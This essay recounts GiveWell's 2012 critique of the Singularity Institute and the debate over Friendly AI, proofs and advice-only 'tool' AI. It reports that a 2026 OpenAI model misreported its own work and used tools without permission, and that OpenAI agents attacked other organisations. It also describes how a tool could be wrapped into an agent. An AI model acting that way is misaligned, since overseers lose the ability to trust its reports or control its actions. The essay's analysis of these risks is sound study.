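# GiveWell's 2012 evaluation of the Singularity Institute: the objections, the replies and the institute's change of course in 2013

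## Why did GiveWell evaluate the Singularity Institute, and what did it conclude?

The Singularity Institute (SI) was a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on the safety of future artificial intelligence far more capable than people. In May 2012 GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, declined to recommend it. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, gave the reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong. He thought a catastrophe would become more likely if people accepted the institute's arguments, and he advised donors to withhold their money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, replied over the summer. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it spent that year moving from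 public outreach to mathematical research.

### The two organisations

At the start of 2012, GiveWell's staff were its founders, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, and three full-time analysts. It searched for charities in which a donation does an unusual amount of good, published its research, and judged itself by "money moved", the sum that donors gave to the charities it recommended. GiveWell (2012) put that sum at over $5 million for 2011, up from about $1.5 million the year before, against expenses of $356,000. GiveWell (2012) also noted that all the strongest charities it had found worked in global health and nutrition. An evaluator of such a charity can ask whether the same activity has worked elsewhere and what it cost, but SI had no activity that could be checked this way.

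The Singularity Institute had a larger budget than GiveWell. ProPublica's page of its tax filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists revenue of $946,356 and expenses of $955,744 for 2011, more than two and a half times what GiveWell spent. Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute on 27 July 2000, according to the wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and its stated aim at the time was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

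Eleven years later its work had spread well beyond that. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists among its achievements papers on AI risk and decision theory, the Singularity Summit (a yearly conference with about 1,000 attendees) and LessWrong (a community for the study of rationality with over 100,000 visitors a month). It also describes the institute as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Michael Vassar was the institute's president at the time. Muehlhauser had arrived as an intern in April 2011, joined the staff as a research fellow in September and become executive director in November, so he had run the institute for about six months when Karnofsky's post appeared.

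### The institute's case in six steps

Karnofsky paraphrased the institute's reasoning, as he understood it, in six steps before criticising it. The steps are also a fair introduction to the terms used in the dispute.

1. There is some chance that within 20 to 100 years someone will create an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Karnofsky meant by this a computer "vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way", which is a stronger sense than the common one of a machine that matches people.
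2. The AGI will probably have a utility function and try to maximise it. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. To maximise it, an agent estimates how likely each outcome would be after each action open to it, weights the numbers by those probabilities, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total.
3. Superior intelligence will make the AGI so powerful that it can reshape the world to raise its score, and people will be unable to stop it.
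4. The content of the utility function therefore becomes crucial. A "Friendly" function is one in reasonable harmony with what humans want, and an AGI that had one would change the world for the better by human standards. An "Unfriendly" AGI would essentially wipe out humanity, or worse.
5. Without great care the function will be Unfriendly, since the things that humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible. The machine needs no malice for this. If the function leaves out something people care about, its destruction costs the machine nothing.
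6. It is therefore crucial to develop "Friendliness theory", a body of theory that would help to ensure, before the first strong AGI runs, that its utility function is Friendly. Whoever develops the theory could build the AGI with it, or publish it for the use of others.

The disaster in the fourth step is an example of an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The institute's supporters gave enormous weight to reducing such risks because so many future lives depend on it.

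Karnofsky accepted part of the institute's argument. Early in 2011 he told its staff he agreed that Unfriendly AI was an existential risk, and that a Friendly one, if somebody could create it first, would be astronomically beneficial. In 2012 he made three main objections. He doubted that any theory could make an all-powerful maximiser safe, he saw no reason why an AGI had to act when it could just advise, and he thought the case relied on a sudden jump from specialised programs to AGI. He also questioned whether AGI was near, whether it would be as powerful as the institute supposed, and whether an Unfriendly one would attack people when it could negotiate with them. But he wrote that if these other doubts had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's scenario likely enough to warrant investment. His case therefore rested mostly on the three objections he developed himself.

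### Two years of contact

The evaluation began because GiveWell's readers had asked several times what it thought of the institute. Karnofsky gave a provisional answer in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post published that June. He knew the subject only from LessWrong, the related blog Overcoming Bias and talking with Vassar. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and regretted that many people laughed the topic off, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor. He planned to learn more and to attend that year's Singularity Summit.

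In the comments under that post, one reader objected that GiveWell's standard methodology did not suit the problem of Friendly AI, and Karnofsky agreed. In August he wrote that the usual arguments for charities of this type bothered him because they were "non-contingent", meaning that they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the specific proposal and the people who were to carry it out. Evaluating charities consists largely of distinguishing between proposals and between teams, and an argument that works for all of them is of little help with that. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether his position had changed, he answered that he still endorsed all three points of the original post.

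In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, and several colleagues. According to his notes, they said that Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality, that Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of confusing fields such as nutrition, and that others were trying to publish in academic venues. The institute was also doing theoretical work, much of it on how a program could keep rewriting its own source code without changing its goal. The staff put expenses at around $500,000 a year and the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Both sides treated these figures as rough estimates, and they were low. ProPublica lists revenue of $914,898 and expenses of $644,669 for 2010.

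Karnofsky then asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity. The staff had no immediate plans for more funding, although they thought that building a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once they had the groundwork and the team. For GiveWell's ordinary purposes this nearly settled the matter, because the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. Karnofsky still wanted to know whether to tell existing donors to keep giving (a "hold") or to stop (a "sell").

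Karnofsky told the staff that his own intuitions mattered little because he knew so little about AI research. He gave more weight to the fact that the people who ought to know more about the subject mostly ignored the institute's arguments or disagreed with them along the same lines as he did. In reply, the staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, had found none, and had become a donor. Karnofsky said that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind.

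Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who years later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), released that July, contains an edited transcript and their emails up to 24 June. Karnofsky objected that building safety tools so early was "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn replied that he put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and that somebody with a terminal disease does not wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. He compared the task to defusing a bomb. Amodei distrusted the comparison because there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different from what they imagined, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky was willing to assume there was a bomb, but thought that people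 who knew nothing about bombs had little to offer the bomb squad. A year later he went further and raised an objection closer to Amodei's, that the institute's work could increase the danger.

In their emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn narrowed their disagreement to one scenario, in which the first AGI resembles Google Maps in that it works out the best plan and displays it, and people decide what to do. Tallinn eventually tried to state Karnofsky's view as a probability of more than 99% that, barring other disasters, the first AGI would be of this kind, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to create an AGI of another class. Tallinn's own estimate was less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. He agreed that anyone with Karnofsky's belief would see very little value in the institute's work. Karnofsky answered that this was not exactly his position but might be close enough,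 and that he thought it even more likely that specialised AI would make the institute's work irrelevant before any AGI existed. He attributed their differences more to philosophy and guesses about how people would behave than to computer science. Tallinn thought the disagreement about this one probability was enough to explain why they valued the institute so differently, without looking for deeper causes.

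This exchange seems to have made Karnofsky more willing to stand by his own objections. In February he had deferred to people who knew the field. By 2012, after many more conversations with supporters and knowledgeable sceptics, he had concluded "for the moment" that nobody could dismiss his objections as a layman's misunderstandings.

Scope was still an obstacle, since GiveWell had confined itself to areas such as international aid. It dropped that restriction on 8 September 2011, when *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) introduced a new arm of its research, open to any giving opportunity of any form in any sector. GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, was to take about 25% of GiveWell's research time, and donors had committed at least $1 million to it in advance. GiveWell had met several people able to give $1 million or more, as well as the foundation Good Ventures,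 and wanted to produce research that major philanthropists could use. After the change, GiveWell could no longer answer readers who raised SI by saying that it fell outside GiveWell's scope.

### The post of 11 May 2012

Karnofsky published his criticism only on LessWrong, not on the GiveWell blog, because he expected everyone who would be interested to see it there. This also put it in front of the institute's own community. He used only information that the institute had made public.

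In his summary, he found the institute's argument for its work "both wrong and poorly argued". He saw several traits in the organisation that he associated with ineffective charities, and he rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Given the institute's finances at the time, he judged that withholding funds would probably serve its mission better than donating. He did not want the institute to lose all funding, however, and he called the reduction of existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

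Karnofsky considered the institute's theory far more likely to have no effect on the risk of human extinction than to change it, but he held that if it had any effect, it would raise the risk. He did not claim to have proved this. He described the institute's arguments as too vague for a tight rebuttal, and hoped that the replies would establish what the institute believed.

GiveWell as an organisation endorsed only the decision not to recommend SI. Other staff agreed with that decision, but Karnofsky asked readers to attribute the specific arguments to him alone, because his colleagues had not necessarily engaged with each of them. Most of the post is therefore Karnofsky's own critique, although it is commonly described as GiveWell's.

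He hoped for one of three results, or a mixture of them. New arguments might persuade him that the institute was an outstanding opportunity, in which case he would probably try to raise money for it. The institute might accept his objections and become a better organisation within a few years. Or it might fail to change and lose some of its supporters, whose money would then be free for other approaches. He expected any of these results to be good for the institute's mission, though perhaps not for the institute itself.

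He also said what could change his mind. He could not promise to read every comment, but he promised to read and consider up to 50,000 words that the institute had expressly authorised as its response and cleared for publication. The executive director or a majority of the board had to give the authorisation. This condition gave the institute a reason to choose carefully, because its official answer could lower his opinion of it as easily as raise it. More impressive achievements or endorsements might also change his mind.

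Nine people had reviewed a draft, including Amodei, Hassenfeld, Good Ventures co-founder Cari Tuna and Nick Beckstead. Karnofsky thanked them but cautioned that they did not necessarily agree with him. Beckstead had argued with him in the comments on the 2010 blog post, saying that even very small reductions in existential risk could be worth paying for.

Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had also seen a draft, and his comment appears at the top of the published version. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered by the institute in clear argumentative writing. He put the criticism about advice-giving AI in the second group. Karnofsky counted this candid comment as a significant point in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser admitted past failures in how the institute was run,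 but on the technical argument he admitted only that it had not explained itself well, so he and Yudkowsky could still contest the substance.

The exchange then ran as follows:

- **11 May 2012:** Karnofsky publishes the post. Muehlhauser responds beneath it with a long comment on the institute's organisational changes since September 2011.
- **12 June 2012:** Yudkowsky replies on a single topic, the proposal for AI that only advises.
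- **10 July 2012:** Muehlhauser replies to the post point by point.
- **By September 2012:** Karnofsky has answered both men in the comments under their replies, and adds a note to the original post that records this.

Muehlhauser designated the two replies and his earlier comment as the institute's authorised response. By his count they came to 13,940 words, a little over a quarter of what Karnofsky had offered to read.

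## Would an AI given a "Friendly" goal have been safe?

In his first objection, Karnofsky granted SI nearly everything it hoped for. He supposed that it had built an AGI and written a formal argument, which it believed to be airtight, that the AGI's utility function was Friendly. He also supposed that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still estimated a more than 90% chance that switching the AGI on would lead to an outcome about as bad as an Unfriendly AI would bring.

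He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He did name three places where the design could fail:

- **The formula may not match the programmers' values.** They might want people to be happy, for instance, and write a function that gives high scores to smiling faces.
- **The formula may match the values, and the values may be disastrous.** A function that faithfully expressed the wish to end all suffering might score highest in a world with nobody left to suffer.
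- **The machine's model of the world may be wrong.** Its starting assumptions, or its way of comparing predictions with observations, could contain a flaw that stays hidden until the machine has substantially changed its surroundings.

By the institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these would probably be enough to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky expected that there were other kinds of failure he had not thought of. His 90% estimate looks extreme if his list is nearly complete, and much less so if it is only a beginning. If a design has to survive *k* independent sources of error and survives each with probability *q*, it survives them all with probability *q* to the power *k*. With only the three named sources, a 10% chance of surviving them all means a *q* of about 0.46, so the design would be more likely than not to fail on each point, even after 100 experts had looked at it.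 With ten sources, *q* is about 0.79.

The list rested on the general premise that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". A feedback loop here means regular real-world testing that shows a designer whether the work is succeeding. The thought experiment has none, because the finished machine is first tested when it is launched, and nobody can stop it afterwards.

### The comparison with cryptography

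Karnofsky took his main illustration from Wei Dai, a cryptographer who wrote on LessWrong. Dai feared that researchers would prove a design safe and then find a mistake in the proof or in its definition of safety. He said this still happened often in cryptography after decades of work on such proofs, and he expected proofs of Friendliness to be harder.

Cryptographers call a scheme "provably secure" when they have proved that it meets a definition of security, which specifies what an attacker can do and what counts as breaking the scheme. Usually they prove that anyone who broke the scheme could solve a mathematical problem that everyone believes to be hard, such as factoring a very large number. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) describes three weaknesses in such results. Nobody has proved that the underlying problem is hard,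 the definition may omit something that real attackers can do, and the proof may be wrong. For example, Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" digital signature scheme in 2007, and Hwang and colleagues showed in 2009 that it was easy to break. The original four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

The definition was at fault in the case of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely. In 2002 the cryptographer Mihir Bellare and colleagues analysed the part of SSH that encrypts messages. They found a theoretical weakness in the protocol as specified, and proved that any of several small changes would make it secure. Seven years later Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, recovered secret text from the standard protocol. They also showed that the same attack worked against the obvious implementation of one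 of the variants Bellare's group had proved secure.

SSH sends data in packets, and the first 32 bits of each packet give its length in encrypted form. The server has to decrypt the first block to learn how much data to wait for. Only when all of it has arrived can the server check whether anyone has tampered with the packet. The basic attack exploits this order:

1. The attacker copies an encrypted block from a connection and sends it back into the same connection as the first block of a new packet.
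2. The server decrypts the block and reads its first 32 bits as a length, although they are really part of somebody's message.
3. The attacker feeds in random blocks until the server reports that the tamper check has failed. The amount of data this takes reveals the number that the server read.
4. The attacker turns that number into 32 bits of the original message.

The last step is to work out the original text with a little algebra. Let *x* be the stolen block, *a* the encrypted block that originally preceded it, and *b* the encrypted block that precedes it in the new position. In the encryption mode that SSH used by default, the original text is *a* ⊕ D(*x*), where D is decryption with the secret key and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. In the new position, the server reads *b* ⊕ D(*x*). The attacker cannot compute D(*x*), but it appears in both expressions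 and cancels out, so the original text equals what the server read ⊕ *a* ⊕ *b*. The attacker has seen both *a* and *b* on the network.

In this form the attack always works, but it needs about 134 million blocks on average. OpenSSH, which accounted for more than 80% of SSH implementations, rejected implausible lengths, which cut the chance of recovering 32 bits to about 1 in 262,000 per attempt. The practical danger was limited, but the proof should have ruled out the attack. Albrecht and colleagues explained that the proof's model of an attacker did not distinguish between the different ways decryption can fail. It also did not explicitly allow for a server that has to decrypt some data to find out how much data to expect.

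Karnofsky's 100 checkers could be very good at finding a false step in an argument and still miss an assumption that they all share. Someone could have confirmed every line of the SSH proof without discovering that its model lacked a feature of real servers.

Cryptographers were able to correct both the protocol and the theory, a chance that Karnofsky's thought experiment rules out. In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) built a more realistic model of the attacker and proved a different mode of SSH secure in it. The repair reached users slowly. In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack in a scan of the internet in late 2015. *Provable Security in the Real World* (Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, 2011), the review that Dai recommended, concludes from such cases that proofs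 have an important role in designing and analysing systems, but that attacks can fall outside their scope.

Another reader asked Dai why proofs of Friendliness should be as unreliable as proofs of security, when proofs that ordinary algorithms work correctly seem to fail less often. Dai suggested that people can test an algorithm first and discard it if it fails, so they are less likely to try to prove something false, and that a correct algorithm is easier to define than a secure system. He thought Friendliness was even harder to test for and to define than security. This is a good reason to expect more failures than in cryptography, but neither he nor Karnofsky had a failure rate from which to calculate 90%.

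### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) was glad that Karnofsky recognised how hard the problem was, but suspected that the 90% figure referred to a caricature of Friendly AI in which researchers prove something very carefully and then trust their lives to it. He himself claimed that an AI might work if its programmers proved its self-modification stable, and that disaster was certain if they tried to do without proofs.

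Yudkowsky's interest in proof came from the idea of a machine that rewrites its own code many times. If each rewrite had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the machine's goal, the chance of the goal surviving 10,000 rewrites would be 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. By contrast, he pointed out in a 2005 comment that MIRI reprinted, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the axioms are consistent.

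But a proof that the goal will stay the same is no evidence that the goal is good. Yudkowsky therefore thought most of the safety had to come from "proving the right thing". He thought most goals that seem plausible at first glance and can be proved stable would kill everyone. He wrote that 90% was too low if Karnofsky was imagining researchers who relied on the proof alone.

Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could be so sure that researchers would fail, if he was imagining ones who also took great care over what to prove. He argued that the human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, which limits what people want and how many hidden traps there are in describing it. Researchers could also design the AI to help find their mistakes, he said. He cited his own proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), under which an AI would work out what humanity would want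 if people knew more and thought more clearly. In his view, Karnofsky could be 90% certain of failure in advance only if he knew something that all those intelligent people were going to miss.

This is a fair challenge to the number but a weaker answer to the worry behind it, because a problem can be finite and still too large to solve without trial and error. A commenter under the reply noted that someone had recently hacked Google's Chrome browser by chaining together 14 bugs. Chrome is also finite, and many capable programmers had worked on it. People can also expect a mistake without being able to identify it, just as a programmer can be confident that a large program will fail the first time it runs without knowing which line is wrong.

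Yudkowsky came close to Karnofsky's premise when he said he would be "pretty relaxed" about the outcome if humanity had 200 years to solve the problem with human-level intelligence and there were "no penalty for guessing wrong". The second condition amounts to having a feedback loop, which Karnofsky complained was missing from the institute's plan.

His own certainty also needs more support than he gave it. He asked Karnofsky how anyone could know in advance that a carefully proved design would fail, but he was himself sure that every unproved design would. In a 2013 post, MIRI took the same position with the slogan "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely would not. The rest of the post is more cautious. It describes proofs as a useful complement to testing, suggests that formal proof might cover only the top layer of control in an early AGI,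 and concedes that Friendliness seems much harder to specify than security because it involves a good deal of philosophy.

### Does the objection depend on a safer alternative?

In his July reply, Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and did not argue that the 90% should be lower. He added difficulties Karnofsky had not mentioned. The AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic picture of what the world consists of. The best researchers might not be clever enough to build a Friendly AI, or nobody might be altruistic enough to choose it over an AI that would let them rule the universe. The idea of Friendly AI might even be incoherent, because although the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, nothing shows that an agent can steadily pursue a fixed set of preferences about the world.

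Muehlhauser argued instead that the first objection "punts" to the second, the proposal for an AI that only gives advice. Karnofsky had written that his argument up to that point showed only that Friendliness theory could achieve "at best only a limited reduction" in the danger. Muehlhauser said that if the advisory AI was no safer, the first objection showed only that the theory might reduce the risk without removing it, and that the institute had always said this.

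Muehlhauser is right on the arithmetic. The institute expected a powerful AGI to cause catastrophe by default. If its theory lowered the probability from nearly 100% to 90%, it would prevent catastrophe in about one case in ten, an enormous benefit to anyone who cares about future generations. The remaining 90% risk counts against the work only if another approach has a better chance, or if the theory leads someone to launch a machine when they would otherwise have waited.

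Karnofsky rejected the claim in the comments. He believed advisory AI was one safer approach, but even if he was wrong, there might be others that the institute had not thought of, including some that would become possible only with future tools and progress on AGI. He thought the particular approach to safety that the institute was promoting was highly dangerous. Muehlhauser replied that they were talking past each other. He said that studying the alternatives was part of a Friendly AI team's job, and that a self-improving agent that carried out humanity's extrapolated wishes was only one of the designs under consideration.

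Karnofsky was right on the logic. His first objection requires only that some safer course exist, not that it be the one he described in his second. But nobody can compare the risk of a known approach with that of an unnamed one, so his rejoinder gave donors little useful information. Muehlhauser's defence also had a drawback, because it described the institute as a place for experts who would choose between designs, when its founders had set out to build one particular design.

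In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky described how development by experiment might work. He supposed that somebody had found an efficient approximation to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. The program would calculate the best policy and display it. People would question it about the consequences and, if the policy looked destructive, adjust the utility function and run it again. If the policy looked safe, they would use other means to carry it out. They would automate more of the process only after repeated success. He argued that this would be better than developing Friendliness theory before any AGI existed.

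Yudkowsky answered that the first step would fail. AIXI predicts its sensory data by combining a huge number of possible programs, and its designers don't know how those programs represent the world. They can tell it to maximise some feature of the data it receives, but they can't refer to anything outside that data. He said that nobody could yet solve even a toy version of this problem, in which the world is the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules) and the goal is to make gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Experimenters who adjusted the goal would therefore still need some theory of how to state one. This is a serious objection to starting from AIXI, but it leaves open whether designers could shape a system's behaviour without writing down its goal at all.

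### Testing in today's laboratories

AI companies have since taken that route. They train a model on examples and feedback, test how it behaves, and revise it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep pace with frequent improvements to its models. Experts also carry out "deep dives" to check that the tests measure the right things, which is much like Yudkowsky's concern about proving the right thing.

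In September 2026 such tests stopped a release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to press on with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported.

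Karnofsky preferred this kind of development. OpenAI's researchers found the faults by observing the model, and the company lost a product launch because of the mistake. The case does not test Friendliness theory, however, because nobody had given the model a proved utility function. It also differs from the thought experiment because OpenAI could decide not to release the model.

Tests before release do not catch everything, either. In August 2026 TechSpot reported that OpenAI was slowing its development of AI after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. OpenAI responded by treating its work on monitoring, alignment and containment as more urgent. This was feedback too, but it came from a real failure that harmed outsiders, and it was useful only because people could still act on it.

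The institute's side doubts that good results on weaker systems will carry over to much stronger ones. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the Alignment Forum, compares the problem with cryptography because a system more intelligent than its designers may find ways of pursuing its goal that they never foresaw. A test can only show what a system does with the options it has, so a weak system may behave well because its goal is good or because nothing harmful it could do would succeed. Its designers can't tell which from its behaviour until it becomes stronger.

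One of Karnofsky's own failure points supports this doubt. If a flaw in the machine's model of the world appears only after it has transformed its surroundings, earlier experiments will not reveal it. Experiments would help only if the machine's power grew slowly enough for the flaw to show while people could still intervene. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly accounts for danger before release by requiring safeguards during the development of models that reach its "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company intends to deploy them.

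GPT-6.1 Astra offers some evidence for both sides. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month. The next version was less honest and less likely to stay within its instructions, so the earlier model's results did not carry over even after a small update. But the researchers noticed the change because they tested the new model itself while they could still withhold it.

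## Is an AI that only gives advice safer than one that acts?

In his second objection to SI's plan for a Friendly AGI, Karnofsky distinguished a "tool", which works out the best action and shows it to people, from an "agent", which works out the best action and takes it. He believed that a tool would be safer than an agent, even one built with the best Friendliness theory anyone could reasonably hope for. As far as he could tell, SI ignored the idea and made the danger worse by encouraging people to concentrate on agents.

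### Two sets of instructions

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program isn't designed to make users follow its route, so nothing in its design would lead it to trick them. Karnofsky allowed that one could fit a utility function to its behaviour, as to any behaviour, but no single quantity drives what it does. He thought that every application he knew of worked in essentially the same way. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers, but it could instead display its top candidates with a score beside each.

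He then put the distinction in general terms. Both kinds of program first calculate, from the data they have, which action would most increase the quantity the user wants to raise. An agent then executes that action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well.

Karnofsky reasoned that wherever programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can also choose what follows it, and he believed this was possible in most or all modern software. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself works this way, since a mind has to consider and score several actions before it carries any out. Neither of the tool's two steps is an instruction to raise *P* in the world, so he thought it would be a category error to describe such a program as wanting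 something. It might misinterpret a question and put the wrong option first, but he saw no reason for it to lie about its results.

People around SI had already discussed an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, and Karnofsky distinguished his tool from it. He had come across two versions of the oracle. In one, it is an Unfriendly AI locked in a box, and its keepers hope to control it by force. In the other, its designers have given it a utility function that makes it "wish" to answer helpfully, and he expected that function to be about as hard to construct as Friendliness. A tool would have no motivation of any kind, so nobody would have to confine it or get its utility function right.

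Some readers replied that the second version was what everyone else meant by an oracle. Even in that sense, an oracle differs from a tool because it has a lasting aim, to answer questions well, which could give it a reason to influence which questions people ask. A tool has a *P* only while it is handling a request.

If people had a tool with the intelligence of an AGI, they could ask it for help with Friendliness theory, and Karnofsky thought its help might make all earlier work on the subject irrelevant. They could also use it to find out what a proposed utility function would lead to before giving that function to an agent.

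### The program in the emails with Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had discussed the same idea a year earlier in terms of computer code. Karnofsky's first version had two lines, one to predict the result of a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction. Tallinn doubted that anyone could mark off a class of AI that did not maximise something, since even an oracle might implicitly maximise the chance that its answer was true. Karnofsky then wrote a longer version, which works as follows:

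1. Turn the user's request into a scoring rule that gives every outcome a number.
2. Take an action from the list of all possible actions and predict its outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score the predicted outcome. If the score beats the best so far, store the action and its score.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for every other action on the list.
5. Report the stored action to the user.

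Suppose someone asks a program for the fastest of three routes, which take 40, 35 and 50 minutes. The program stores the first, replaces it with the second, skips the third and displays the second. To turn the program into an agent, a programmer would only have to change the last step, from displaying the route to driving it. The program does have a utility function, and it searches for the action with the highest score. When Karnofsky says that a tool has no "driving" utility function, he means that it looks up the best action without any instruction to carry it out.

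Karnofsky also told Tallinn how he imagined each function working. The program would understand requests about as well as a person does. It would predict by the same method as the human brain, once scientists had worked that out, but with better hardware and more data than any person could process. Its report would break the action into parts and show what to expect at different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him.

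Tallinn chose the prediction function. He and Karnofsky had agreed to treat the program as a full AGI, better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, and nearly all of that ability had to be in this one function. Tallinn called it a "rug" that covered all the potential problems. He asked what would guarantee that such a system did no damage while working on an extremely hard question, such as one of the great unsolved problems of computer science. It might, for example, turn the planet into computing hardware. Karnofsky answered that people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that computers routinely evaluate complicated formulas without interfering in the world.

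Nothing in the five steps would obtain extra hardware, so Karnofsky was right about the program as he wrote it. But he wrote only an outline, and whether the full program would be harmless depends on how its prediction function works. He described what that function would achieve without explaining how.

Karnofsky and Tallinn came closer to agreeing about deliberate misuse. Karnofsky agreed that an advice-only program would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about an accident. He thought it would be safe with well-meaning users who accepted checks from others. Tallinn pointed out that a short "master" program could turn it into an agent by repeatedly querying it for which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sending them. Karnofsky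 conceded that such an extension was probably, though not definitely, easy. His argument for tools therefore concerns accidents, and it assumes that nobody changes the program to carry out its own advice.

### Self-improvement, data and the race for power

By 2012 Karnofsky had heard three main arguments that an AGI would have to be an agent, or would become one. He answered each briefly and offered to say more about any that SI chose to defend.

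Many people told Karnofsky that an AGI would almost certainly come from a program that rewrote its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He accepted neither claim. He noted that self-improving programs had not led to many "explosions" so far, and argued that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, and produce a new tool. He also expected that any software capable of that kind of self-improvement would already be intelligent enough to serve as a powerful tool, so its owners would have its advice before they needed to take the risk.

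Karnofsky had also told Tallinn that evolution shaped the human method of prediction through millions of years of trial and error, and that even a very intelligent machine might be unable to improve on it without experiments on a similar scale. Tallinn thought improvements would be easy to find, because human cognition is recent in evolutionary terms, evolution had to build it from unsuitable materials, and it selected for the survival of genes rather than for good reasoning. Neither could settle this by argument. Karnofsky's limit on the number of rounds has a separate weakness, because it doesn't control what the process produces. Someone would still have to make sure that each new version was a tool. That is close to the problem of stable self-modification that SI was working on.

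The second argument was that a tool may need more information to score its options well, and gathering information is an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool takes *D* as fixed. If more data would help, it can report what to collect and why. Its designers might allow it a few simple, safe actions, such as queries to a Google service. Once people had seen that a certain kind of proposal worked as intended, they could stop reviewing it. This answer is coherent, and it also means that Karnofsky wanted people to hand over independence gradually, one domain at a time, on the evidence of experience, rather than rely on tools for ever.

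The third argument was that people would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky thought that anyone who released an AGI for this reason would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed, and would be unlikely to apply Friendliness theory because it would slow the project down. The remedy, in his view, would be security measures against such people. This is persuasive about reckless builders, but it leaves out responsible companies that build agents because customers find them more useful. Such a company might well use a theory of safety if it had one.

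SI had published almost nothing on the question, which bothered Karnofsky as much as anything. Supporters had referred him to a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon as the clearest statement of SI's position. It mentioned a machine that only answers questions, said that such a machine had its own dangers, and cited a paper on Oracle AI by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky read that paper as assuming that an oracle is an agent trapped in a box.

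### Who writes the summary?

Armstrong (2012), *Tools versus agents*, replied to Karnofsky the same month with the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would list both and people would pick the second.

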